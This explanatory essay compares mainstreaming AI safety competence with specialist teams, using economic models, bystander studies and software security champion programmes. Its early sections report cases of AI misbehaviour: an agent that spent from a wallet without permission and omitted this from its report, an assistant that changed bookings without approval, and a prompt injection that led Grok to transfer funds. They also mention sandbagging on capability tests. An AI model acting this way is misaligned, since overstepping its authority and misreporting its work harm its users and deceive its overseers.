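# Spreading AI Safety Competence Across Every Profession or Keeping It in Specialist Teams

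## What it means to spread or concentrate AI safety competence

AI safety competence is the knowledge and skill to recognise, assess and reduce the ways an AI system can cause harm. Organisations that build or use AI have to decide which of their people should have it. They can rely on a specialist team, whose main job is managing the risk. They can also use mainstreaming, which makes a concern part of the ordinary work of people whose main job is something else, such as engineers, nurses or loan officers. Several arrangements lie between these two, and regulators and professional bodies face a similar choice when they write rules. Software companies faced the same question earlier with security, as did central banks with climate risk.

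### Two cases

An engineer at a mid-sized company might connect an AI agent to the payment system so that it can pay suppliers' invoices. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can plan and act without a person directing each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security agency, ASD, wrote with foreign partners, sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. An engineer who has built payment software for years may never have encountered these risks as they arise in agents.

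AI safety competence includes knowing that an agent can mistake the text it reads for an order. Security specialists use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this. ASD gives the example of a phishing email with instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An invoice could carry such instructions too. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an incident in which an attacker raised the permissions of a crypto wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok. The attacker then had Grok decode a Morse code message and pass the transfer order inside it to a second bot, which sent the attacker about $150,000.

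Agents also lose money without an attacker. Another agent, Lobstar Wilde, sent all its tokens, which its operator estimated were worth about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy from simulated sellers, and nine fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually a repeated charge or a price above list. A company also can't rely on an agent's own account of what it spent. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that left its unauthorised spending out of its report.

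Much of the remedy is ordinary engineering. Software outside the agent caps each payment and restricts payments to a list of permitted recipients, so the limits hold even if someone persuades the agent to exceed them. Setting them well requires knowledge that the accounts department has and the engineer lacks, such as which suppliers often change their bank details and which payments the company could never get back. Someone also has to decide which payments need a person's approval. According to CyberScoop, the guidance from ASD and its partners leaves that decision to the system's designers, not the agent, and in this company the designer is the engineer. The company's lawyer also has to learn the limits of payment protocols. Google's protocol for agents records the information each party to a transaction received, which can help in a dispute. But Fortune's *Google can track exactly how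 your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't help when the agent buys something its owner did not approve.

A researcher at an AI developer might test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. A low score is hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the researcher may have used poor prompts and tools, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Telling these explanations apart takes experience with both models and the weapon or attack in question.

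The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable models can sign, suggests that testers have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of designing an accepted test, or three years' work in a relevant field. Signatories also give testers suitable access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Testing can itself do damage. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI got into another company's systems, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

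Few of the researcher's colleagues need this skill. The engineers who run the test network must know how to isolate it, and the executives who decide on release must be able to question the results. Payroll staff need to know where to report a concern.

### Reach, depth and dilution

Many companies have engineers who do the same job as the payment engineer, and each company uses different software and suppliers. A small number of developers test models, and a mistake in their testing reaches everyone who uses the model.

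Reach is the share of relevant decisions that someone with any competence in the risk looks at. Depth is how likely that person is to find and correctly judge a hazard. If a company's engineers make 200 agent connections a year and its three specialists have time to review 20, reach is 10%, however good the specialists are. If the company instead gives every engineer an afternoon's course, reach rises to nearly 100%. But depth may be poor, because an engineer who has heard of prompt injection can still overlook a supplier portal where an outsider could plant text.

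Dilution is the loss of skill, effort, accountability or meaning when many people share a concern. Skill is lost when training amounts to an afternoon course. Effort drops when each engineer assumes that a colleague has checked, and accountability is lost when something goes wrong that nobody in particular had to prevent. Meaning is lost more slowly, as people come to call any project with a completed form "safe". Mainstreaming can avoid dilution and keep specialists, although its purest version has none. Elon Musk took that position when he answered criticism of his AI company xAI by saying that everyone's job is safety.

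### Awareness, skill, duty and authority

A company that says it is spreading AI safety could mean that it is spreading awareness, skill, formal duty or authority. Awareness is knowing that a hazard exists and whom to tell about it. Skill is being able to find the hazard, judge it and reduce it. A formal duty is a rule that makes a person or organisation accountable for dealing with the hazard. Authority is the power to delay, change or stop a decision because of its risks. An organisation can spread any one of these without spreading the others.

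Awareness is the easiest kind of AI safety competence to spread. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief, proposes three levels of training. At the basic level, everyone learns which AI systems the organisation uses, what can go wrong with them and how to raise a concern, and a training record is sufficient documentation. People whose role requires AI also learn the limits and failures of their particular system. At the top level, those who operate or oversee high-risk systems learn to recognise malfunction and override the system, and their employer assesses their competence at least once a year. A clerk with basic training knows that a credit-scoring model can be biased, but finding the bias in last month's decisions requires someone trained at the top level, however much basic training the clerk receives.

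A testing team can have skill without authority. The EU code requires developers to give testing teams access to the model, information about it, time, computing power, staff and engineering support, but not the power to hold back the model. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, so a team could do excellent work and still be unable to stop the release.

European law also imposes a broad duty to promote AI literacy without guaranteeing that staff become skilled. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, at first required every organisation that provides or uses AI systems to ensure, as far as it could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among its staff. The European Commission later proposed dropping this direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*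 (2026) explains. Since July 2026, organisations have had to take measures that "support the development" of literacy. The duty covers firms of any size in any sector, but Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the German regulator's guide to the rule, says that a firm need not guarantee any level of knowledge in any employee or appoint an AI officer. A lack of literacy can still count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results.

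Finally, an organization can give authority to someone who is unable to use it well. *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle*, a standard from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions among its measures. Suppose the company in the payment case follows this advice and requires a finance manager to approve every payment above $10,000. The manager receives an invoice with altered bank details and a confident summary from the agent. The manager could stop the payment but approves it, having never learned what an altered invoice looks like.

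*Article 26* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. An organisation must also suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These obligations start in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education.

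### Arrangements between the extremes

Six arrangements recur, and they differ most in who can stop a decision.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | Who can stop a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist team alone | Full-time risk staff | The central budget | The team, if executives have given it a veto; otherwise the executives |
| Hub and spokes | A small central group and named staff in other departments | The centre for the hub, often the departments for the spokes | Department heads, unless the hub can take the matter higher |
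| Champions | Members of ordinary teams, part-time | Their own teams, in working hours | The team's manager; the champion can persuade or call in specialists |
| Independent second line | Reviewers who neither build nor run the system | The central budget, kept apart from the project's | The reviewers, where a launch needs their approval |
| Training for all staff | Everyone | The training budget and every department, in working hours | Whoever could stop it before |
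| Duties in professional rules | The individual practitioner | The practitioner or the employer | The practitioner, by refusing to sign; the professional body can punish afterwards |

If only a specialist team handles AI safety, the payment engineer files a request and waits. The reviewers know the risk well but know very little about the company's suppliers, and they see only the projects that someone sends them.

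In a hub-and-spokes arrangement, a named person in each department, such as finance, handles routine AI safety questions and takes the hard ones to a small central group. The central group writes the methods and keeps departments from solving the same problem differently. It can close once the departments can manage without it.

A champion remains a member of the engineering team, with the same manager and deadlines as everyone else. The advantage is that the champion works closely enough with colleagues to ask, for example, whether the agent really needs permission to add new recipients. The weakness is that the champion's safety work takes time from the team's other work, and the manager who wants the launch also writes the champion's appraisal.

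An independent second line is one way to counter this pressure. The term comes from a way of dividing risk work in which the people who build or run a system are the first line, separate reviewers are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* follows the same pattern. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, for example a chief risk officer, monitors how they handle those risks and must not also run the business that produces the risks. An audit function or similar body reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

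Training all staff adds knowledge but does not change who makes the decisions. Professional rules go further because they place the duty on the person rather than the post, although people still need the skill to know when to refuse. An auditor or structural engineer who answers to a professional body has a reason to refuse a signature the employer wants, and keeps that duty in the next job.

Organisations can have specialist safety teams and also spread safety competence among other staff. A developer that follows the EU code has expert testers and an independent risk executive. It also looks for signs of a healthy risk culture among the rest of its staff, such as anonymous survey results showing that employees know how to report a concern and feel comfortable doing so.

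### Three levels of the choice

A company that chooses between spreading safety competence and concentrating it is deciding how to divide a fixed payroll. Safety courses take engineers' time away from the product, and a specialist's salary could have paid for another engineer. The chief executive can make this decision and reverse it a year later.

No single manager can decide how safety competence is divided between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. Developers know how the model behaves in tests, while deployers know what the agent can access. ASD (2026) discusses an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the agent could not undo the removal. The model's developer could test for a general tendency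 to take shortcuts, but is unlikely to have tested for this waiting list. If competence stays with developers, deployers have to trust that the developers foresaw their case.

The widest level covers professions and regulators. A government can build one expert AI authority, or it can expect bank supervisors, medical regulators and accounting bodies to learn enough to handle AI in their own fields. The EU does some of each. Its AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. But a bank that uses a high-risk system can meet its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules already in financial law.

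Safety competence can look ample at one level and scarce at another. For example, a developer may have a large, excellent safety team while its customers have no one with that competence.

### The case for each side

The argument for spreading competence is that harm often depends on local detail. Whether an agent's payment limit is sensible, for example, depends on an office's suppliers, accounts and habits, and the people who work there see problems first. Staff can now connect an agent without a technical department's permission, so a central team may not have a list of what to review. Specialists can help with difficult cases only if local staff recognise them as difficult.

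One argument for concentrating competence is that specialists judge hazards better. Rare hazards are hard to learn about from a course, and a person who examines systems all year will see patterns that an engineer sees once in a career. An engineer with a launch date also has an incentive to find no problems, which a reviewer with a separate manager and budget does not share. Some of the work is hard to spread for security reasons. Each additional person with access to an unrestricted model increases the risk of a leak, and the EU code has developers limit the number of people with the most direct access to a model's parameters. A named team can also be held accountable for a failure, which is difficult with 2,000 people who all took the same course.

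Most people on either side would agree that the model tester needs to be an expert and the payroll clerk does not. They disagree about the payment engineer. Those who want to spread competence expect two days of training to teach the engineer when to call for help, while those who want to concentrate it worry that the training will make the engineer too confident to ask.

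## When spreading catches more hazards and when concentrating does

The payment engineer's two days of training may help the company a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the other engineers do. Training one engineer in a hundred changes little if an attacker needs only one badly connected agent to reach the payment system. But one expert may be enough if every team shares a flaw that a single good test would expose. Economists have worked out how the best division of effort depends on the way individual efforts combine.

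### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Safety inside an organisation is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to produce it. Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that the amount can also equal the smallest or largest contribution. Varian applied the three rules in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n people and F is the combined effort that protects the system.

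| Rule | Formula | Who free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Everyone except the person who gains most from safety relative to the cost of effort |
| Weakest link | F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Nobody can lean on the others' work, but everyone settles at the level of the least willing |
| Best shot | F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | As with total effort, everyone but one |

Reading a long log of an agent's actions is close to a total-effort case, because each hour of reading adds something no matter who does it. A payment system that an attacker can enter through any connected agent is a weakest-link case. Searching for a flaw in a model that all teams use is a best-shot case, because one team's discovery can protect the rest. Many real systems mix the three.

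In Varian's model, each person values a working system at v and pays c for each unit of effort. The probability that the system works, P(F), rises with F, but by less and less. Each person chooses an effort x that maximises

v × P(F) − c × x

and so stops when one more unit of effort costs more than it is worth to that person.

Suppose a failure would cost the finance team $500,000 and the marketing team $100,000, and an hour of checking costs either team $100. Marketing will pay for an hour only if it cuts the chance of failure by at least 0.1 percentage points, while finance will pay for one that cuts it by as little as 0.02 points. Under total effort, finance therefore keeps checking after marketing would have stopped, and marketing does no checking. Even finance stops too early, because it ignores marketing's losses. For the company as a whole, an hour is worth paying for if it cuts the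 chance of failure by at least about 0.017 points.

Under the weakest-link rule, finance gains nothing by checking more carefully than marketing does, so both stop at marketing's level. The company would want both to continue until another hour from each, costing $200 in total, cuts the risk by only 0.033 points. Finance could gain by paying for some of marketing's checks.

The two rules also call for different forms of accountability. Under total effort, Varian shows that it is enough to fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. Under the weakest-link rule, making one party pay for every failure does not work in general, so a court or regulator has to set a standard of care for everybody and make anyone who falls below it pay. A company could similarly make one team answerable for the log and set a minimum standard for every engineer who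 connects an agent.

Weakest-link systems become hard to keep safe as they grow. If 100 teams each have an independent 99% chance of having connected their agents soundly, the chance that all 100 have done so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. Raising every team's chance to 99.9% would increase that to 90%, while making one team perfect and leaving the others unchanged would increase it only to 37.0%.

The company can reach the same 90% without improving the teams. If a central check finds and fixes nine out of ten unsound connections, each team's chance of a remaining fault falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A weakest-link problem is therefore a reason to cover every team. Mainstreaming can do this, and so can a central control that every connection has to pass through, such as a payment cap. The central control works only for hazards its designers anticipated, and only if no team can bypass it.

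In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory by having people contribute in turn. The theory predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and the results strongly confirmed this. But people in a laboratory know which rule applies, while an engineer may not know whether a colleague's careful work makes up for a careless connection elsewhere.

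The order in which people act matters too. A developer finishes a model before a deployer connects it to anything, so the developer can leave safety work to the deployer. Varian finds that when reliability depends on total effort, acting in sequence never makes a system more reliable than acting at the same time and can make it less reliable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a related result for a developer of general-purpose AI and a company that adapts it to a particular field. If the regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the adapting company alone, the final product can be less safe than with no rule, because the developer counts on that company to meet the minimum and invests very little in safety itself. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be wary of placing every duty on deployers.

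### Rewarding output and neglecting safety

Employees also respond to what their employer measures and rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time teaching the basic skills that the tests measure and less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

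The simplest case takes only a few lines to derive. An engineer spends t₁ hours on new features, which the company can count, and t₂ hours on safety, which it can't. The company pays a salary b and a bonus a for each hour's worth of features. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, so the cost to the engineer, C, depends only on total hours. The engineer maximises

b + a × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

If the engineer moves one hour from safety to features, total hours stay the same, so C does too, but pay rises by a. Each further hour moved has the same effect, so the engineer keeps moving hours until t₂ is zero. This happens with any bonus above zero.

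Without a bonus, the engineer has no financial reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage and no bonus.

The result is so stark because effort moves freely between the tasks. Sometimes safety work makes other work easier. For example, automatic payment tests can let an engineer add features faster. An engineer who wants the bonus for features will then write some tests anyway, so the company can safely offer a larger bonus. Many engineers also care about safety for its own sake, and a small bonus is unlikely to change that.

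Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that one person should be responsible for each task, and that the tasks that are hardest to measure should go to one employee and the easiest to another. The company can then reward measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. This is an argument for giving safety work to a specialist team on fixed pay and feature work to separate engineers who earn bonuses.

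It applies only where the company can separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to do so, since maintaining quality is often part of producing output. While writing the connection, the payment engineer decides which permissions the agent gets. A specialist can review that decision later, but the engineer may have made it in a hurry. For work like this, the company has to reduce the bonus for features or find some way to measure safety.

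A champion whose manager counts only features faces the same incentives as the engineer in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it, which is useful when performance is hard to measure. The company can therefore help by reserving hours for safety work and not letting the manager use them for anything else.

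*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) also finds that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from neglecting poorly rewarded tasks. But it finds that firms have less reason to do so when moral standards motivate the workers and, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom, when the tasks are closer substitutes. The case for separating safety work therefore depends on details of the model that a company would struggle to check.

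The real-world evidence in the 1991 paper concerns pay, not safety. At fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the model, companies avoid such bonuses because a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. It seems reasonable to expect a similar effect when engineers have launch targets, but the restaurant evidence doesn't show how large it would be.

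### Diffusion of responsibility

People may also do less simply because they know that others could act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The classic experiment is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and then one of the voices, a recording, appeared to have a seizure. The students could not hear how anyone else was reacting, and the researchers timed how long each student took to get help.

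Among students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut out at about two minutes. The share was 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students). Those who failed to act were often visibly upset, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided, not indifferent. When the researchers later asked what had crossed their minds, the most common answer was that they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

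A lower chance that each person acts does not have to mean a lower chance that someone does. If each of n people acts independently with probability P, the probability that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

With the experiment's figures, the calculated chance that at least one listener helps is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The extra listeners almost exactly made up for the drop in each person's willingness to help, but help came later. After 45 seconds, about half of the single listeners had responded, while nobody in the largest group had.

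Later studies support the effect on individuals. Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, describe a 1981 review in which people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers.

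Bystanders can behave quite differently in real emergencies. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1. The conflicts had about 16 bystanders on average, including any friends of the people fighting. A fight is also obvious to everyone nearby, and they can see whether anyone has intervened.

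A hazard at work is usually less obvious. An agent with too many permissions makes no noise, and an engineer can't tell whether a colleague has already reported it. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examines employees' willingness to take problems to management. According to Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. Each person was less willing to raise a problem when more colleagues knew about it, even after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would help.

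Diffusion of responsibility also weakens the case for having several people check the same decision. Two people who each independently catch 90% of hazards will together catch 99%. But if both relax and catch only 60% each, the pair catches 84%, less than one careful person would alone. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows formally that adding people to a task can make a system less reliable for this reason. A company that spreads a concern can reduce the problem by making one named person responsible for each decision, as a champion scheme can do.

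### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company makes 1,000 decisions a month about its AI systems, such as which data an agent may read or which payments it may approve. Twenty of them are hazardous. The specialists have time to review 100 decisions a month and catch 80% of the hazardous ones they review. All results are averages over many months.

If the specialists pick decisions at random, their 100 reviews include two hazards, and they catch 1.6. Suppose the company instead trains all its staff, and someone who can catch 10% of hazards reviews each decision. The staff then catch two. The specialists' reach of 10% multiplied by their depth of 80% means they catch 8% of all hazards. The staff have a reach of 100% and a depth of 10%, so they catch 10%, slightly more than the specialists.

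Champions can do better by choosing which decisions the specialists review. Suppose champions look at every decision and flag 40% of the hazards, which is eight, and 5% of the 980 safe decisions, which is 49. The specialists receive 57 cases, have time for all of them, and catch 80% of the eight hazards, or 6.4. The champions only need to flag hazards at a higher rate than safe decisions, and can leave the full assessment to the specialists.

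| Arrangement | Cases reviewed by specialists | Hazards among them | Hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists review at random | 100 | 2 | 1.6 |
| All staff trained, no specialists | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Champions send cases to specialists | 57 | 8 | 6.4 |
| The same, with time for only 20 reviews | 20 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| The same, with 100 reviews, but champions flag 20% of safe decisions | 100 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
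| Specialists pick 100 decisions that hold half the hazards | 100 | 10 | 8.0 |

The champions' advantage nearly disappears if the company cuts the specialists' capacity to 20 reviews. The champions still send 57 cases, but the specialists review only about a third of them and catch 2.2 hazards. Too many false alarms have a similar effect. If champions flag 20% of safe decisions, the specialists receive 204 cases, review fewer than half, and catch 3.1 hazards.

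The last row of the table favours concentration. If specialists can tell in advance which 100 decisions hold half the hazards, they catch eight without any champions. They might be able to identify those decisions if most hazards involve a few recognisable features, such as permission to move money. They also need a complete list of decisions to choose from.

In general, let N be the number of decisions and H the number of hazards. The specialists can review K cases and catch a share s of the hazards in them. Champions flag a share h of hazards and a share f of safe decisions. The number of flagged cases is

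flags = h × H + f × (N − H)

and the number of hazards caught is

caught = s × h × H × min(1, K ÷ flags)

The last term is the share of flagged cases that the specialists have time to review, assuming they can't tell which flags are serious. Random review catches s × H × K ÷ N hazards. If staff each catch a share t of hazards, together they catch t × H. If specialists choose which cases to review, and those cases contain a share q of the hazards, they catch s × q × H.

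The formula gives the accuracy each group needs. Training beats random review if staff catch more than 8% of hazards. Champions can flag up to about 9% of safe decisions before they overload the specialists. If they flag about 32%, the champions and specialists together catch only two hazards, the same as the trained staff alone. Once the specialists are overloaded, champions do better than random selection only if they flag hazards at a higher rate than safe decisions.

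The comparison is somewhat unfair to specialists because it ignores the time champions spend. If a champion spends ten minutes on each decision, 1,000 decisions take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Suppose the 100 reviews take three specialists. Adding a fourth would raise the number of hazards caught by random review from 1.6 to 2.1, so in this example champions would catch far more hazards in the same hours. This could change if champions were worse at spotting hazards. Software security has a longer record of how many champions companies appoint.

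Diffusion of responsibility would change the result for training. Suppose five trained people see each decision instead of one. If each independently catches 10% of hazards, together they catch 41%, or 8.2 of the 20. But if each relies on the other four and catches only 2%, the group catches 1.9, slightly fewer than the 2 that one attentive person would catch. Even if all five stay attentive, people who took the same course may miss the same hazards, so the other four would add little.

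### A few grave hazards or many small ones

Counting hazards gives a duplicate payment of $50 the same weight as the loss of a customer database. Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 hazards are minor and would each cause one unit of harm. The other two are grave and would each cause G units.

Champions may be worse at spotting grave hazards, particularly if these are rare and unlike anything in the champions' daily work. If they flag 40% of the minor hazards but only 10% of the grave ones, they prevent 5.76 + 0.16G units of harm after specialist review. If specialists instead work without champions and review the 100 decisions with the most at stake, which contain the two grave hazards and two of the minor ones, they prevent 1.6 + 1.6G units.

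| Harm from one grave hazard (G) | Prevented with champions | Prevented when specialists choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 21.8 | 161.6 |

The two arrangements prevent the same amount of harm when G is about 2.9, because champions catch 4.16 more minor hazards and specialists catch 1.44 more grave ones (4.16 / 1.44 ≈ 2.9). When G is higher, concentrating prevents more harm, even though the specialists catch only 3.2 hazards in total and the champions' arrangement catches 5.9.

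This depends on the specialists knowing where to look. If grave hazards lie in decisions that seem ordinary, such as access to a small supplier's website, the specialists may do no better than if they chose at random. They would then prevent 1.44 + 0.16G units, which is less than champions would prevent, however large G is. High stakes alone therefore don't justify concentrating competence.

The company can also combine the arrangements. The champions' flags take up about 57 of the 100 reviews, and the specialists can spend the other 43 on the highest-stakes decisions. If those 43 include both grave hazards, the company prevents at least 5.76 + 1.6G units, more than either arrangement prevents alone. If the grave hazards are spread across all 100 high-stakes decisions, the gain is smaller, and the company has to decide how many of the champions' cases to leave unread.

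### Authority, learning and hidden problems

The example assumes that catching a hazard prevents the harm, but someone also has to be willing and able to change the decision. If managers overrule half of the specialists' findings, only 3.2 of the 6.4 hazards caught in the champion case are acted on. Trained staff with the authority to stop an agent could prevent more harm than better-qualified reviewers who can only advise. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues interviewed managers and professionals in several industries and found that how often speaking up led to useful action depended on the listener's formal power and whether the listener worked in the same unit as the speaker.

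The example also holds everyone's skill constant. If specialists tell champions which flags were right, the champions may improve. If they flagged 60% of hazards instead of 40%, the number caught would rise from 6.4 to 9.6, more than the specialists catch by choosing cases themselves. Skill can also decline, for instance if champions leave or the systems change faster than the course. A specialist team that sees only the cases others send may lose touch with how staff use AI.

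Finally, the example assumes that people report what they notice. Ethical Systems' *speak up and call out culture* observes that employees are often reluctant to report wrongdoing because of power relations at work. A champion might see eight hazards and keep quiet about four because the manager wants to launch on Friday. The specialists would then catch 3.2 instead of 6.4, and the missing cases could well be the grave ones, because those would delay a launch most. Specialists who choose their own cases face a similar problem if they rely on project teams to describe the decisions. Reviews of randomly chosen cases find few hazards each, but a team can't avoid being selected by leaving a worrying detail off a form.

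## Champions and staff-wide training in software security

The worked example used an assumed figure of 40% for the share of hazards that champions flagged. Software companies have appointed champions for about twenty years, and nearly every large employer also puts its whole staff through security courses. Companies have mostly recorded how the champion schemes run and which security activities go with them. The courses have been tested more strictly, including in experiments that left some employees untrained for comparison.

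### From security team to champion

In 2004, Microsoft made a series of security steps, called the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for its main products. Its later guidance for other companies described advisers from outside a project, who reviewed its security, and "team champions" inside the project, who negotiated and tracked the security requirements and kept in touch with the advisers.

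Asthana, Ifland and colleagues, who worked at companies such as Siemens, Boeing and Dell, explained in 2019 why development teams needed champions. A central security team often has only a handful of people, too few to support every product. Universities rarely teach developers security and employers rarely hire them for it, so they depend on the central team for advice. Each product line also has its own way of working, so someone who knows it has to translate the company's rules. Developers also tend to see the security team as "bad cops" and ask for an exemption the day before a launch.

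The shortage has lasted. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies in Germany for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*. They again heard about low security awareness and unsuitable processes, problems that a lack of skilled staff made worse.

### How a champion scheme works

The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Security champions* requires every delivery team to nominate at least one champion, who should have a strong interest in security but need not be an expert. OWASP SAMM, a public method for assessing how securely an organisation develops software, allows a developer, tester or product manager to take the role. Amazon Web Services' *Build a Security Champions Program* recommends an enthusiast who likes to teach and reports problems honestly. Honesty matters because the champion's reports can delay colleagues' work.

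Requiring one champion per team ensures that every team has one, but some of the nominees will be reluctant. Asthana and colleagues describe senior developers whom managers have "voluntold" to help after a bad audit or a customer's complaint, and say that such improvised schemes usually struggle or fail. If champions are volunteers instead, a team that cares little about security is unlikely to produce one.

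The new champion then needs training. OWASP SAMM recommends extra courses and regular briefings from the security team. Some companies run contests in which developers break into a dummy application, hoping the developers will apply the lessons at work. According to Asthana and colleagues, developers often don't apply them if the contest is all the company offers.

Time for champions is harder to get than training. Under OWASP SAMM, champions get a set number of hours a week for security, as the multitask model recommends. But the hours come from the team's budget, and AWS warns that teams won't commit them consistently unless top executives back the scheme. In OWASP's *Security Champions*, the founder of a scheme at a company with more than 15 development teams says time and money were the biggest concerns at the start. Forrester's *Four Things You Should Know About Security Champions Networks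 (But Probably Don’t)* describes champions who struggle to combine the role with their main job, and advises companies to agree the hours in advance and keep the role narrow.

Much of a champion's daily work is answering small questions. Say a developer in the payments team adds a page where suppliers upload invoices, and an automated scanner reports 40 possible flaws. Most are false alarms, but the developer can't tell which. In *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps*, Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar (2022) analysed 48 practitioner talks, webinars and panel discussions. They describe developers who need the security team several times in one round of testing, first to sort the warnings and later to check the repairs. A champion on the payments team can deal with the familiar warnings in minutes. The champion can also ask, before anyone writes the page, whether suppliers need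 to upload files at all.

When a problem is beyond the champion's skill, or the team refuses to fix it, the champion takes it to the central group. AWS recommends that champions supply the information and others decide whether to accept the risk or stop the release. If the central group takes two weeks to reply, the team will probably have launched already.

Champions also change jobs or lose interest. Forrester suggests reviewing their workload once or twice a year and letting disengaged champions step aside. Sometimes firms abandon the whole scheme. Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, looked at 70 firms with more than one security assessment and found that many had created or abandoned a champion group between assessments.

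### What BSIMM counts

Those assessments come from the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, which began in 2008 with nine firms. Assessors conduct about 20 interviews at a firm to determine which activities on a standard list it performs. Examples include using automated code review tools, hiring outsiders to attack the firm's software, and creating an internal website about security. The firm's score is the number of listed activities it performs. Breaches and vulnerabilities aren't counted, so a firm can raise its score without making its software safer.

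Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) covers 130 firms and 126 activities. The table compares it with an earlier edition, BSIMM6, using figures from McGraw's *Four Software Security Findings* (2016). The last three rows come from dividing figures in the other rows.

| | BSIMM6 | BSIMM14 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 78 | 130 |
| Central specialists | 1,084 | about 3,600 |
| Champions | 2,111 | about 7,500 |
| Developers | 287,006 | about 270,000 |
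| Developers per specialist | 265 | 75 |
| Developers per champion | 136 | 36 |
| Champions per specialist | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The two editions cover different sets of firms, so the growth doesn't show what a typical firm did. But the number of champions per specialist barely changed. Across these firms, champions supplemented specialists rather than replacing them.

Black Duck counts the two groups together as 11,100 security professionals, which exaggerates the labour available. If each champion spent four hours a week on security, 7,500 champions would supply as much time as 750 full-time staff. Champions are also unevenly spread. In the 2023 data, 80 firms had champions and 50 had none. Those 80 firms had an average of 93 champions but a median of 40, so a few very large schemes pull up the average.

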